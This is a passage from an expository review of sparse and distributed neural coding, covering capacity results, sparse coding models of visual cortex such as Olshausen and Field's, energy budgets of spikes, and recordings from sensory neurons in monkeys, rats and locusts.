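Representing several things at once is harder. Suppose one group of units codes a dot's horizontal position and another its vertical position. Dots at (1, 1) and (2, 2) activate the same units as dots at (1, 2) and (2, 1), namely those for horizontal 1 and 2 and vertical 1 and 2, so the active units don't show which pair is present. This is the same difficulty as with Mollon's yellow Volkswagen and silver Citroën, and it is now called the binding problem.

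Units for combinations of horizontal and vertical position solve it, but a separate unit for every combination is expensive. Coarse coding needs fewer units, provided the dots are far apart. For facts such as "chimpanzees like onions", Hinton and colleagues suggested using separate groups of units for the one who likes and the thing liked, so that the two patterns do not fall on top of each other. Even then the network can hold only one such fact at a time unless it has copies of the groups. They did not regard this as a fatal flaw, since people also seem able to process only a few structures of one type at once. (Networks trained on several items at once later became evidence for the localist side.)

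### When sparseness raises capacity

Willshaw's figures come from a network with thresholds and all-or-none synapses. In 1990, Rolls and Treves examined whether sparse codes also help networks with other types of neurons and learning rules.

They began with linear neurons, whose firing rate is proportional to the weighted sum of their inputs. Such a neuron has no threshold to remove weak unwanted signals. If synapses can only grow stronger, stored patterns interfere with each other whenever they share an active input. Firing rates are never negative, so the interference cannot cancel. Avoiding it entirely requires patterns that share no active inputs, which limits their number to 1/a, where a is the activity ratio. The network can then store ten patterns at a = 0.1 and 100 at a = 0.01. Sparseness raises capacity here, but patterns that share no active units form a local code.

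Sparse patterns lose their advantage if a synapse also weakens when its output neuron is active and its input is firing below average. For example, the patterns 1100 and 1010 over four inputs share one active input. Subtracting the average rate of 0.5 from the first pattern gives +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. When the second pattern arrives, its two active inputs contribute +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel. With this rule, a linear network with N inputs can store up to N independent associations.

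For neurons with a threshold, sparseness raised the number of distinguishable patterns under every learning rule that Rolls and Treves considered. In Willshaw's network, the upper limit grows as 1/a², where a is the fraction of neurons active in a pattern. With ten of 1,000 neurons active, this gives 10,000, not far above the 7,000 pairs in the table. The formula fails for extremely small patterns. With one active neuron it gives a million, although only 1,000 such patterns exist. If synapses can weaken as well as strengthen, the number of patterns can far exceed the number of inputs, provided that both input and output patterns are sparse.

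Rolls and Treves measured capacity by the number of patterns stored, and noted that the total information stored can depend on sparseness quite differently. They expected the brain's codes to be sparse enough for storage but distributed enough to generalise and survive damage. As evidence they cited recordings from the taste system of monkeys, scored on a scale from 0, for a neuron that responds to only one taste, to 1, for a neuron that responds equally to all. The average fell from 0.87 at the first relay in the brainstem to 0.39 in the orbitofrontal cortex, which also receives signals from sight and smell. The trend fits their account, but the experiments used only six stimuli, and a neuron that responds to one of the six may respond to many others that were not tested.

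Later mathematics made it clearer which patterns need to be sparse. Baldi and Vershynin (2021), in *A theory of capacity and sparse neural encoding*, studied how many random pairs a single layer of threshold neurons can learn when its weights can take any value. For n inputs, K pairs and outputs that are each active for a fraction q of the items, they proved that learning almost certainly succeeds in large networks if

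2Kq × ln(K/n) < n

and almost certainly fails if the left side is larger. (The proof leaves a narrow margin around the boundary, and K has to be much larger than n.) With ten times as many pairs as inputs, q has to be below about 2.2%. If the outputs are active half the time, the limit is only about twice as many pairs as inputs.

Each output neuron has to separate the items that should make it fire from all the others, and it is easier to separate a few items than half of them. Sparse output patterns therefore have an advantage even though there are far more dense ones. Baldi and Vershynin also proved that a simple Hebb rule can find suitable weights, though their guarantee covers somewhat smaller loads.

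### Földiák's comparison

Földiák brought these considerations together in a table in 2002:

| Property | Local | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational capacity | very low | high | very high |
| Memory capacity | limited | high | low |
| Speed of learning | very fast | fast | slow |
| Generalisation | none | good | good |
| Interference | none | controlled | strong |
| Fault tolerance | none | high | very high |
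| Simultaneous items | unlimited | several | one |

Representational capacity is the number of items a code can distinguish, and it grows with the number of active units until half are active. Memory capacity is the number of associations a network can store, and it is low for dense codes, as in Willshaw's network. Each dense pattern carries a lot of information, so the synapses can store fewer patterns. A local code has one unit per item, so the number of units limits its memory capacity before the synapses do.

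How fast a network learns depends largely on whether one layer of synapses is enough. An output neuron that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can learn only linearly separable mappings, in which some choice of weights puts every "yes" item above the threshold and every "no" item below it. Other mappings need several layers, which usually train more slowly and require many labelled examples.

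Hinton and colleagues give an example with three-letter strings that start with W or L, continue with I or E and end in G or F. Of the eight strings, only "wig" and "leg" count as words. Suppose each letter has its own unit, so that each string activates three of the six units. "Wig" and "leg" together contain the same letters as the non-words "weg" and "lig". Whatever the weights, a unit that receives input from these six gets the same combined input from the two words as from the two non-words, so both words cannot be above its threshold while both non-words are below it.

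If units for the pairs WI, WE, LI and LE replace the four units for the first two letters, there are still six units, but only two are active for any string. Weights of 1 from WI, LE and G give "wig" and "leg" a total of 2 and every other string at most 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates these two from the rest. Of the 256 ways to label the eight strings "yes" or "no", 104 are linearly separable with the letter units, 146 with the pair units, and all 256 with a local code of one unit per string.

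According to Földiák, sparse codes make a larger fraction of mappings separable. In this example, the gain comes from units that represent combinations, which give the network more independently adjustable weights. Low activity alone may not be enough. When Baldi and Vershynin kept the number of inputs fixed and made random input patterns sparser, the number of pairs that one layer could learn hardly changed.

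The rows for generalisation and interference show neither for a local code, because its patterns never overlap. Földiák saw this as a dilemma, since an animal whose code makes fine distinctions never meets exactly the same situation twice and so can never use what it has learned, while one whose code makes only coarse distinctions confuses things it should tell apart. In a dense code, nearly all patterns overlap, and adding one association usually means retraining on all the old ones. In a sparse code, a new association affects only the old ones whose patterns share active units with it. The "good" for generalisation assumes that similar items have overlapping patterns, which is not true of random patterns.

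The "none" for a local code's fault tolerance applies when each item has only one unit. Duplicate units would protect the code, as they would protect grandmother cells. Földiák adds that sparse codes can survive damage better than dense ones when the units are very unreliable or when whatever reads the pattern needs it to be nearly exact.

A local code can represent any number of its items at once because each active unit still stands for its own item. In a distributed code, adding patterns together eventually activates all the units of an item that is not present, the "ghost" of the ASCII example. If 1,000 units represent 7,000 items with random patterns of ten active units each, about 50 items can be active together before we should expect one ghost. With 500 active units per pattern, the limit is five. Földiák's limit of "one" applies to compact dense codes such as ASCII, in which most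 possible patterns stand for something.

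## Learning a sparse code from natural images, 1987 to 2008

Földiák's comparison assumes that the units of a sparse code already stand for useful properties. A brain has to acquire such units through evolution or experience. From the late 1980s, researchers studied whether the statistics of ordinary scenes could determine what the units should stand for. They focused mainly on the line-sensitive simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had described in the primary visual cortex (V1). The pattern of light and dark that best drives such a cell is its receptive field.

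### Why natural images allow sparse codes

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, tested how filters shaped like these receptive fields respond to photographs. Each filter, a Gabor function, is a small patch of light and dark stripes that fade out towards the sides. Its response is the sum of each pixel's brightness multiplied by the filter's value at that pixel. The response is near zero on a patch of clear sky, where the light and dark stripes cancel, and large on an edge that lines up with the stripes.

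Field photographed six scenes in England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads. Field kept the number of filters roughly equal to the number of pixels but varied the filters' bandwidth, the range of stripe widths each one responds to. The narrower a filter's bandwidth, the more stripes it has and the larger the area it covers.

Field used two artificial images to show that the best bandwidth depends on the images. The first consists of dots scattered over 1% of the pixels. A list of pixel values needs only 1% of its entries to describe it, while a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of stripe patterns that run across the whole picture, needs nearly all of its entries. The second image is a sum of ten such patterns, so the Fourier transform needs ten entries out of 65,536, and the list of pixels needs a large share.

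Natural scenes fall between these extremes. The most active filters captured the largest share of the variation in the photographs when the bandwidth was between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency). Many simple cells have bandwidths in this range. With such filters, most responses to a natural image are close to zero and a few are large.

Field acknowledged that six photographs were too few to prove anything. *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (Field, 1994) used 55 scenes and scored the filters' responses by their kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. The usual formula divides the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean by the square of the variance, then subtracts 3 so that a bell curve scores 0. A response that is 0 nine times in ten, and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal probability, scores 7. Kurtosis was highest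 when the filters' bandwidths matched those of cells in the visual cortex.

Field traced the sparseness to the images' phases, which describe how stripes of different widths line up. At an edge, stripes of many widths change from dark to light at the same place. Shifting all the stripes at random turns a photograph into a cloudy texture with the same amount of each stripe width but no edges. The same filters then give responses that follow a bell curve. The filters therefore reveal sparseness already in the scene, where smooth surfaces meet at relatively few edges.

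### Compact codes and sparse codes

Engineers already had a standard way to code images efficiently, called principal component analysis. It finds the pattern along which a set of images varies most, then the pattern at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Keeping the first few patterns and dropping the rest gives a compact code in which the same few units describe every image.

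Field's code discards nothing. Each filter is about as likely to be active as any other, and a different small subset is active for each image. Field therefore thought that simple cells convert one kind of redundancy into another rather than reduce it in Barlow's sense. Correlations between pixels become a predictable pattern in each cell's responses, which are mostly near zero. A later stage could remove this redundancy by ignoring the weak responses.

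Principal components also look unlike receptive fields. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, computed them for 8-by-8-pixel patches. The first few were broad, blurry gradients, and most of the 64 resembled no known cell's receptive field. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, so it gives the same components for photographs and for the cloudy texture without edges.

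Olshausen and Field used a picture of squiggly lines to show that the statistics of pixel pairs don't capture lines. They generated a new image that matched the picture's statistics for every pair of pixels up to eight pixels apart, and it contained no lines. When they instead matched the joint statistics of 3-by-3 pixel blocks, short lines appeared. Any two points lie on a line, so it takes at least three to distinguish a line from scattered dots.

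### Földiák's network of 1990

In Field's studies the experimenter chose the filters. Földiák had meanwhile built a network that learned a sparse code by itself, using only information available at each connection. Its input was a grid of 8 by 8 pixels showing horizontal and vertical bars. Each of the 16 possible bars appeared with probability 1/8, independently of the others. The network had 16 all-or-none output units, and after each picture it adjusted itself by three rules:

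1. The connections from the pixels follow a Hebbian rule. When an output unit fires, its connections from active pixels grow stronger and those from silent pixels grow weaker.
2. The output units inhibit one another through connections that follow an anti-Hebbian rule. If two units fire together more often than they would by chance, the inhibition between them grows. If they do so less often, it shrinks.
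3. Each unit adapts its threshold. If it fires in more than a target fraction p of the pictures, the threshold rises, and if it fires in fewer, the threshold falls.

In symbols, where x is a pixel, y an output, q a feedforward weight, w a lateral weight (zero or negative) and t a threshold, the changes are

Δqᵢⱼ = β yᵢ (xⱼ − qᵢⱼ),  Δwᵢⱼ = −α (yᵢyⱼ − p²),  Δtᵢ = γ (yᵢ − p)

The constants α, β and γ set the speed of learning. Földiák set p to 1/8. If two units fire independently, each for 1/8 of the pictures, they both fire for 1/64 of them, which is p². Two units that start to learn the same bar fire together far more often, so the inhibition between them grows and pushes them to learn different bars. The thresholds keep every unit in use and fix the activity ratio in advance.

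After training, each output unit responded to one bar, so a picture with three bars activated three units. The 16 units could describe about 65,000 combinations of bars, including ones the network had never seen. *Asynchronous Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks* (2025) recounts that Földiák objected to winner-take-all schemes, in which only the best-matching unit fires, because they limit capacity and generalisation. The paper reproduces the result with bars and notes that later work used this type of network to obtain edge detectors from natural images.

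Földiák chose p to suit the pictures, and he did not derive the three rules from a single quantity that the network minimises, so it is hard to say in what sense its code is the best one. *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network for Online Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2015) later derived a network with similar connections from an explicit objective and trained it on natural images.

### Olshausen and Field's objective

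Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then both at Cornell University, began with the objective. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, published in *Nature* in June 1996, treat a patch of an image as a weighted sum of basis functions, which later work on dictionary learning calls atoms:

I(x, y) = Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at point (x, y), φᵢ is an atom (itself a small image) and aᵢ is its coefficient, which measures how much of the atom the patch contains. All patches share the same atoms but have different coefficients. A negative coefficient means the patch contains the atom with light and dark reversed.

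Many sets of atoms can describe the same images. Olshausen and Field looked for the set that minimises

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction. The second penalizes active coefficients, with σ setting their scale and λ setting the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy. For S they tried log(1 + x²), |x| and −exp(−x²), with similar results. All three penalize one large coefficient less than several moderate ones with the same sum of squares. In terms of probability, the penalty corresponds to a prior belief that coefficients are usually near zero.

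The coefficients and the atoms are both unknown, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Start with random atoms.
2. Take a patch, hold the atoms fixed and find the coefficients that minimise E.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the patch. What remains is the part of the image that the atoms failed to explain.
4. Change each atom slightly in the direction of this remainder, in proportion to the atom's coefficient. Average the changes over many patches.
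5. Rescale the atoms so that all coefficients keep the same variance, and return to step 2.

The fourth step is a Hebbian rule because the change depends on the product of a unit's activity and the remaining signal. The fifth step prevents the atoms from growing while the coefficients shrink, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

Olshausen and Field first tested the algorithm on artificial images, each built from a few known ingredients such as single pixels or gratings, and it recovered them. They then trained 192 atoms on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. Before training, they filtered the photographs to even out the strength of stripes of different widths, because broad stripes would otherwise dominate the squared error. The algorithm updated the atoms once every 100 patches, and they settled after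 about 400,000 patches.

Nearly all of the atoms had become small edge or stripe patterns. They were localised (confined to part of the patch), oriented and bandpass (selective for a limited range of stripe widths), and together they covered all positions, angles and widths. Earlier learning algorithms had not produced a full set with all three properties. The atoms had an average bandwidth of 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

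The code was also sparser than one with random atoms. At the same λ, training raised the kurtosis of the coefficients from 7 to 20, with a squared error of 10% of the images' variance. The algorithm was trained on photographs with an objective that favored accurate reconstruction and few active units, and it was given no information about edges.

The model explains only part of what simple cells do. Olshausen and Field listed direction selectivity (a stronger response to lines moving in one direction) as unexplained, along with the behaviour of complex cells and later visual areas.

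### Three atoms in two dimensions

The atoms need not be at right angles to one another, and there can be more of them than the data have dimensions, in which case the set is called overcomplete. For example, suppose an image has only two pixels, and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). The input is (1, 1).

Infinitely many combinations of the atoms reproduce this input exactly. One uses the first two atoms with a coefficient of 1 each, and another uses the diagonal alone with a coefficient of 1.41. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute coefficients, it is 2 for the first combination and 1.41 for the second, and any mixture of the two has a larger penalty than the diagonal alone. The penalty log(1 + x²), summed over the coefficients, is also smaller for the diagonal, at 1.10 compared with 1.39.

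A penalty on the squares of the coefficients would instead favour a dense code that uses all the atoms. Both solutions above would have a penalty of 2, but coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71 reproduce the input with a penalty of only 1.

For several inputs, the next table compares how well each atom matches the input (the sum of the products of their pixel values) with the atom's coefficient in the sparsest exact code.

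| Input | Match with each atom | Sparse coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0.71 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1, 0.5, 1.06 | 0.5, 0, 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1.41 | 0, 0, 1.41 |
| (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0.71 | 0, 1, 0 |

In the first three rows, the first pixel stays at 1, and so does its match with the first atom. Yet that atom's coefficient falls from 1 to 0 as the second pixel brightens, because the diagonal atom accounts for more of the input. Each coefficient therefore depends on how much of the input the other atoms account for, which makes the code nonlinear even though the reconstruction is a weighted sum. For example, the codes for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1, 0), but the code for the summed input, (1, 1), is (0, 0, 1.41).

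In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) argued that if V1 uses an overcomplete sparse code, a simple cell should respond somewhat differently from a filter that just adds up light and dark, because other cells can encode part of what it would otherwise encode. They proposed that this explains the weak nonlinearities physiologists had found in simple cells.

Lewicki and Sejnowski (1997), in *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding*, used an overcomplete code to separate more sound sources than there were recordings. Suppose the three atoms represent three speakers, one who reaches only the left of two microphones, one who reaches only the right, and one who reaches both equally. When both microphones pick up the same signal, the sparse solution attributes it to the third speaker. The first two could also have produced it by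 making the same sound at once, but that is less likely if each speaker is usually silent.

### The locally competitive algorithm

Finding sparse coefficients is an optimisation problem, and a brain would need neurons that can solve it. The 1996 method adjusts the coefficients step by step, with overlapping atoms inhibiting each other. Its penalty, log(1 + x²), is nearly flat around zero, so many coefficients end up small instead of exactly zero.

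In 2008 Christopher Rozell, Don Johnson, Richard Baraniuk and Bruno Olshausen published the locally competitive algorithm, which uses a threshold. Each unit has an internal value u, comparable to a neuron's voltage, and an output a, comparable to its firing rate. In one version, the output is zero as long as u is below λ, and u − λ once it is above (negative values work the same way with the signs reversed). The internal value changes according to

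τ duᵢ/dt = bᵢ − uᵢ − Σ Gᵢⱼ aⱼ

Here bᵢ is the match between the input and atom i, Gᵢⱼ is the match between atoms i and j, the sum runs over all the other units, and τ sets the speed. A unit therefore charges in proportion to how well its atom fits the input, leaks, and receives inhibition from active units with similar atoms. Units below the threshold do not inhibit others. If the atoms have length 1, the network settles at the minimum of half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute coefficients.

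For the input (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, the three units receive drives of 1, 1 and 1.41. All three soon become active, but the diagonal unit has the strongest drive and slowly suppresses the other two. Its output settles at 1.31. Its match with each of the other atoms is 0.71, so it inhibits each of the other units by 0.71 × 1.31, or 0.93. This leaves each with an internal value of 0.07, below the threshold of 0.1, so their outputs drop to zero. The reconstruction is (0.93, 0.93), slightly dimmer than the input because of the penalty.

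The competition takes time. For positive inputs, the exact coefficient of the diagonal atom is 1.41 times the smaller of the two pixels, which no single unit that thresholds a weighted sum can compute. The one-pass encoders of later sparse autoencoders have the same limitation. In V1, competition could explain effects beyond the weak nonlinearities of 1997. Zhu and Rozell, in *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding*, used a dynamical model of this kind to reproduce ways that stimuli outside a cell's receptive field alter its response.

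### Other routes to edge filters

Like sparse coding, independent component analysis (ICA) produces edge filters from natural images. ICA looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible, and Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski showed that the filters it finds are localised and oriented. Olshausen and Field had written in 1996 that seeking independence might well lead to results similar to theirs, and that the outputs would probably be sparse too.

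ICA is closely related to sparse coding, so its success does little to weaken the case for sparseness. If there are as many atoms as dimensions and the reconstruction must be perfect, each input has only one possible set of coefficients. Sparse coding then reduces to finding linear filters with sparse outputs, which is what ICA does when the independent sources are sparse. Lewicki and Sejnowski presented their overcomplete method as a generalisation of ICA.

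Restricted Boltzmann machines, which learn to assign high probability to their training images, are less closely related to sparse coding. *Gaussian-binary restricted Boltzmann machines for modeling natural image statistics* describes one that learned 196 filters from patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and the filters closely resembled those from ICA.

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explain why so many methods agree. They reduce them to one learning rule for a neuron with inputs x and weights w:

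Δw ∝ x f(w·x)

In sparse coding the function f is nonlinear because the neuron has a threshold. In ICA the neuron is linear, and the nonlinearity is in the rule that changes its synapses. Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on natural images from which pairwise correlations had been removed. Seven produced localised, oriented filters. The three exceptions were a linear function, which responds only to variance, and two symmetric functions. Reversing the sign of any of the seven produced random-looking patterns.

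The successful functions all move the weights towards filters whose responses have long tails, the property that Field had measured in photographs. Each neuron therefore becomes selective, with high lifetime sparseness, but the population need not be sparse. A single neuron can learn an edge filter under this rule without competing with others. Brito and Gerstner conclude that localised receptive fields require neither an overcomplete code nor sparse network activity.

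It is also unclear how much a brain would gain from edge filters. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, found that ICA's oriented filters reduced redundancy only about 3% more than randomly chosen filters that merely remove pairwise correlations. ICA also did worse than principal components at reconstructing images from a limited amount of information. These results count against Barlow's idea that orientation selectivity exists to reduce redundancy, at least for linear filters. They are weaker evidence against overcomplete sparse coding, which is nonlinear and is meant to describe each image with few active units.

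The learned atoms also resemble V1 receptive fields less closely than pictures of them suggest. According to *Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1* (2023), the original model produces too many elongated filters with several stripes and too few of the blob-like ones that Dario Ringach reported in macaques in 2002. Changing the penalty yields more blobs. But Brito and Gerstner found that the number of neurons and the way the images are filtered before training can affect the shapes more than the learning rule does, so a better fit would not by itself show which rule the cortex uses.

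The match with V1 is good evidence that simple cells suit the statistics of natural scenes, and it shows that a cell could acquire its receptive field by learning, without genes specifying the edge it detects. It does not establish that V1 minimises Olshausen and Field's cost function, or even that few of its neurons are active at once. Those claims depend on how cells respond together, and physiologists later tested them by recording from V1 during natural vision.

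## Energy costs and recordings from sensory systems, since 1995

Barlow argued that sensory relays should save impulses, but he did not work out how much energy an impulse uses. Levy and Baxter (1996) took this energy into account in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* and found that the code with the largest capacity generally does not use energy most efficiently. They predicted what fraction of neurons should be active, and physiologists have since measured that fraction in several animals.

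### Information per unit of energy

A silent neuron still uses energy, because it has to pump ions to keep a voltage across its membrane. Let this cost be 1 unit per short interval, and let an active neuron cost r units. If each neuron is active with probability p, independently of the others, its average cost is

E = 1 + (r − 1)p

and the most information it can convey, in bits, is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

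H alone is largest at p = 0.5, the dense code. The most economical code maximises H/E instead. At the maximum the derivative of H/E is zero, which gives

E × log₂((1 − p)/p) = (r − 1) × H

After substituting E and H, most of the terms cancel and leave log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or

p = (1 − p)^r

| Cost of an active neuron, r | Best active fraction, p | Bits per unit of energy at the best p | Bits per unit of energy at p = 0.5 |
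|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The best fraction of active neurons falls as spikes use more energy, but it never reaches zero, because setting p = 0 turns the equation into 0 = 1. A population that is almost always silent conveys almost nothing, while its silent cells still use energy. At r = 100, a code with one neuron in a thousand active yields 0.010 bits per unit of energy, half as much as the dense code.

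In *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, Balasubramanian, Kimber and Berry extended the argument to neurons with more than two levels of activity. When there is no noise, the frequency of each level in the most economical code is a constant raised to the power of that level's cost. For two levels with costs of 1 and r, the constant is 1 − p, which gives Levy and Baxter's equation again.

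Balasubramanian and colleagues also point out that this code suits an animal with time to spare. A cheetah chasing a gazelle needs information quickly, so a faster but less economical code may be worth the energy. At r = 100, the best code conveys 0.21 bits per neuron in each interval. If the cheetah needs 0.65 bits, about 17% of its neurons must be active instead of 3%. Neural noise can also change the best code considerably.

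There is some evidence that evolution has favoured information per unit of energy over information alone. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on the synapse that relays signals from the retina to the thalamus, a structure on the way to the cortex. In those experiments, electrical currents larger than the natural ones would transmit more information, but the natural currents transmitted the most information for the energy used. This supports the principle behind the equation, but it concerns the strength of one kind of synapse and doesn't show how many neurons are active.

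### What spikes cost the brain

The equation requires a value for r. *Limited synapse overproduction can speed development*, a modelling paper, uses a range of 40 to 120 for the energy needed to conduct a spike relative to that of the resting leak. The best active fraction would then be between about 7% and 3%. But r also depends on how fast an active neuron fires and on what its spikes set off in other cells.

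Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, calculated this energy use for rodents in molecules of ATP, which cells use to supply energy. They estimated that one spike uses about 710 million molecules, slightly more than half for the spike itself and most of the rest for its effects at the synapses. Keeping one neuron and its supporting glial cell at rest for a second uses about 440 million.

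They then compared several ways to represent 100 conditions. A local code needs 100 neurons, with one active at a time. Fifteen neurons are enough if two are active at a time, because they form 105 pairs. Ten are enough if three are active. The next table gives the total energy use of each code, with the energy use of one neuron at rest as the unit.

| Active neurons | Total neurons | Cost at 0.62 spikes per second | Cost at 4 spikes per second | Cost at 40 spikes per second |
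|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 101 | 106 | 164 |
| 2 | 15 | 17 | 28 | 143 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 29 | 202 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 35 | 265 |

A local code that represents 100 conditions with one neuron each wastes energy on 99 resting neurons. It uses less energy than other codes only if active cells fire faster than about 60 spikes per second, or 600 if there are 1,000 conditions. At 4 spikes per second, which Attwell and Laughlin took as a typical rate for rodents, the most energy-efficient codes have about 15% of the neurons active. Energy use is therefore an argument against both local and dense codes, at least when a group of neurons has to represent only one condition at a time.

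In *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) lowered the 2001 estimate of the energy a spike uses. That estimate relied on measurements from the squid giant axon, where sodium flows in while potassium flows out. The two currents partly cancel, so the cell must pump out about four times the minimum amount of sodium. In mammalian cortical neurons the currents overlap much less, and the cell pumps out only 24% more than the minimum. The estimated share of signalling energy used by spikes fell from 47% to 21%, and the receiving side of synapses became the largest user, at 50%.

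The best active fraction must rise when spikes use less energy, although Howarth and colleagues did not recalculate it. With their figures, the most energy-efficient code at 4 spikes per second in the table changes from two active neurons out of 15 to three out of ten.

#### How many human neurons can be active

Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, worked in the other direction, from the energy that the human cortex uses to the number of spikes it can afford:

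1. The cortex takes up enough glucose to make about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP per minute.
2. About half of this, 1.7 × 10^21, runs the pumps that move sodium and potassium across cell membranes.
3. Keeping neurons and glial cells at rest takes 1.3 × 10^21, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes.
4. Reversing the ion flows caused by one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, and the cortex has about 1.9 × 10^10 neurons. The average neuron can therefore fire 0.16 spikes per second, or about one spike every six seconds.

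If a strong signal consists of ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for one neuron in 312 to signal strongly at any moment, provided that all the others are silent. That is 0.3% of the neurons, or some 60 million cells.

The third step makes the result sensitive to error, because it subtracts one large number from another. If keeping cells at rest took 10% less energy, the energy available for spikes would rise by a third. Lennie also tried a set of assumptions that all lowered the energy needed per spike and got an average of 0.94 spikes per second, which would allow about one neuron in 53 to be strongly active. The lower 2012 estimate of the energy per spike would by itself raise the average from 0.16 to roughly 0.22 spikes per second.

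Lennie's limit of 0.3% applies to the whole cortex, whereas Levy and Baxter's equation gives the best fraction for a group of neurons in use. Lennie put the best fraction at about 3% and noted that if active regions had that share of their neurons firing strongly, less than 10% of the cortex could be in use at once. The brain would then have to shift energy between regions as tasks change. In visual cortex, glucose use rises by about half when a person goes from darkness to a flickering display. Lennie calculated that this extra energy would support strong firing in about 1.6% to 4% of neurons.

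The calculation assumes that the brain's total energy use stays nearly constant, and later work on human metabolism supports this. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar found that the brain uses only about 5% more energy during an active task than at rest.

Levy, Hasson and Malach (2004), in *One Picture Is Worth at Least a Million Neurons*, instead estimated the number of active cells from brain scans. They used data on firing in V1 to convert changes in blood oxygen into numbers of neurons, and concluded that a picture of a single object involves at least a million neurons in the areas that respond to objects and about 200 million in the whole visual cortex. The second figure is higher than Lennie's 60 million because it includes neurons that respond weakly. Both estimates are far above the thousand or so active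 cardinal cells Barlow had thought could represent a whole visual scene.

### Faces, natural scenes and sounds

Energy budgets give only averages, so they cannot show which neurons fire for which stimulus. Rolls and Tovee recorded the responses of 14 neurons in the temporal cortex of two macaques to 68 images, of which 23 were faces and most of the rest were natural scenes and food. Each image appeared for half a second while the monkeys kept their eyes on one spot. Rolls and Tovee had selected neurons that responded more than twice as strongly to the most effective face as to the most effective other image.

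A neuron's firing rate provided 0.39 bits of information, on average, about which of 20 faces the monkey was seeing. Identifying one face out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, so the brain would have to combine many such neurons. The same cells provided only 0.07 bits about which of 20 other images was on the screen.

With background firing subtracted, Rolls and Tovee's Treves–Rolls value for sparseness was 0.33 over all 68 images and 0.60 over the faces alone. The neurons were fairly selective for faces but responded broadly among them. A cell that fired for only one of the 68 images would have scored 0.015, and Rolls reports that no cell in this or any of his group's other studies came close to that selectivity. For a set of 24 tastes, textures and temperatures, the averages from raw firing rates were 0.63 in the orbitofrontal cortex, 0.75 in the primary taste cortex and 0.81 in the amygdala.

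High values like these need not conflict with the energy argument. For a given average number of spikes, an exponential distribution of spike counts conveys the most information if there is no noise, and it has a Treves–Rolls value of 0.5. Treves, Panzeri and colleagues (1999) tested the resulting proposal that neurons use exponential distributions to save energy, but they could reject an exponential distribution in 84% of cases for temporal cortex neurons. A model based on slow and fast fluctuations in the neurons' inputs fitted better, which suggests that nearly exponential firing could arise without pressure to save energy.

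Vinje and Gallant tested whether V1 neurons respond more selectively to a whole scene than to only the part inside their receptive field, as the learning models of the 1990s predict. They showed awake macaques movies that imitated the input a cell would receive as the animal's eyes moved over a natural scene. On their reversed scale, where 1 is the most selective, average sparseness rose from about 0.4 when the movie was confined to the receptive field to about 0.6 when it was four times as wide as the field. The responses of pairs of neurons also became less alike.

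The image around a cell's receptive field can thus make the cell more selective, as would happen if cells competed to represent the image. Many other models with inhibition between neighbouring cells would also produce this effect. The experiment could not show that V1 makes its responses as sparse as possible, because it had no reference value for how sparse an optimal code would be.

Tomáš Hromádka, Michael DeWeese and Anthony Zador (2008) recorded from single neurons in the auditory cortex of awake rats by attaching a glass electrode to each cell. This method does not favour active cells, because an experimenter can find a neuron whether or not it fires. At any instant, a typical sound drove fewer than 5% of the neurons above 20 spikes per second. When there was no sound, some neurons fired less than once in 100 seconds. These recordings are better evidence for a sparse population than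 most earlier ones, because the sample included the silent cells.

### Odours in the mushroom body

Insects allow a more direct test because their smell pathway is small and its wiring is well known. In locusts, about 800 projection neurons carry odour signals to the mushroom body, a centre for learning that contains some 50,000 neurons called Kenyon cells.

In 2002 Javier Perez-Orive, Gilles Laurent and colleagues recorded from projection neurons and Kenyon cells while locusts smelled a range of odours. A projection neuron responded to an odour with a probability of about 0.64, and a Kenyon cell with a probability of about 0.11. Projection neurons fired several times a second even without an odour, while Kenyon cells were almost silent and usually fired only two or three spikes in response to one. The code therefore changed from dense to sparse in a single step between the two groups. Part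 of the change came from inhibition that arrived shortly after each burst of input. When the researchers blocked this inhibition with a drug, Kenyon cells responded to more odours.

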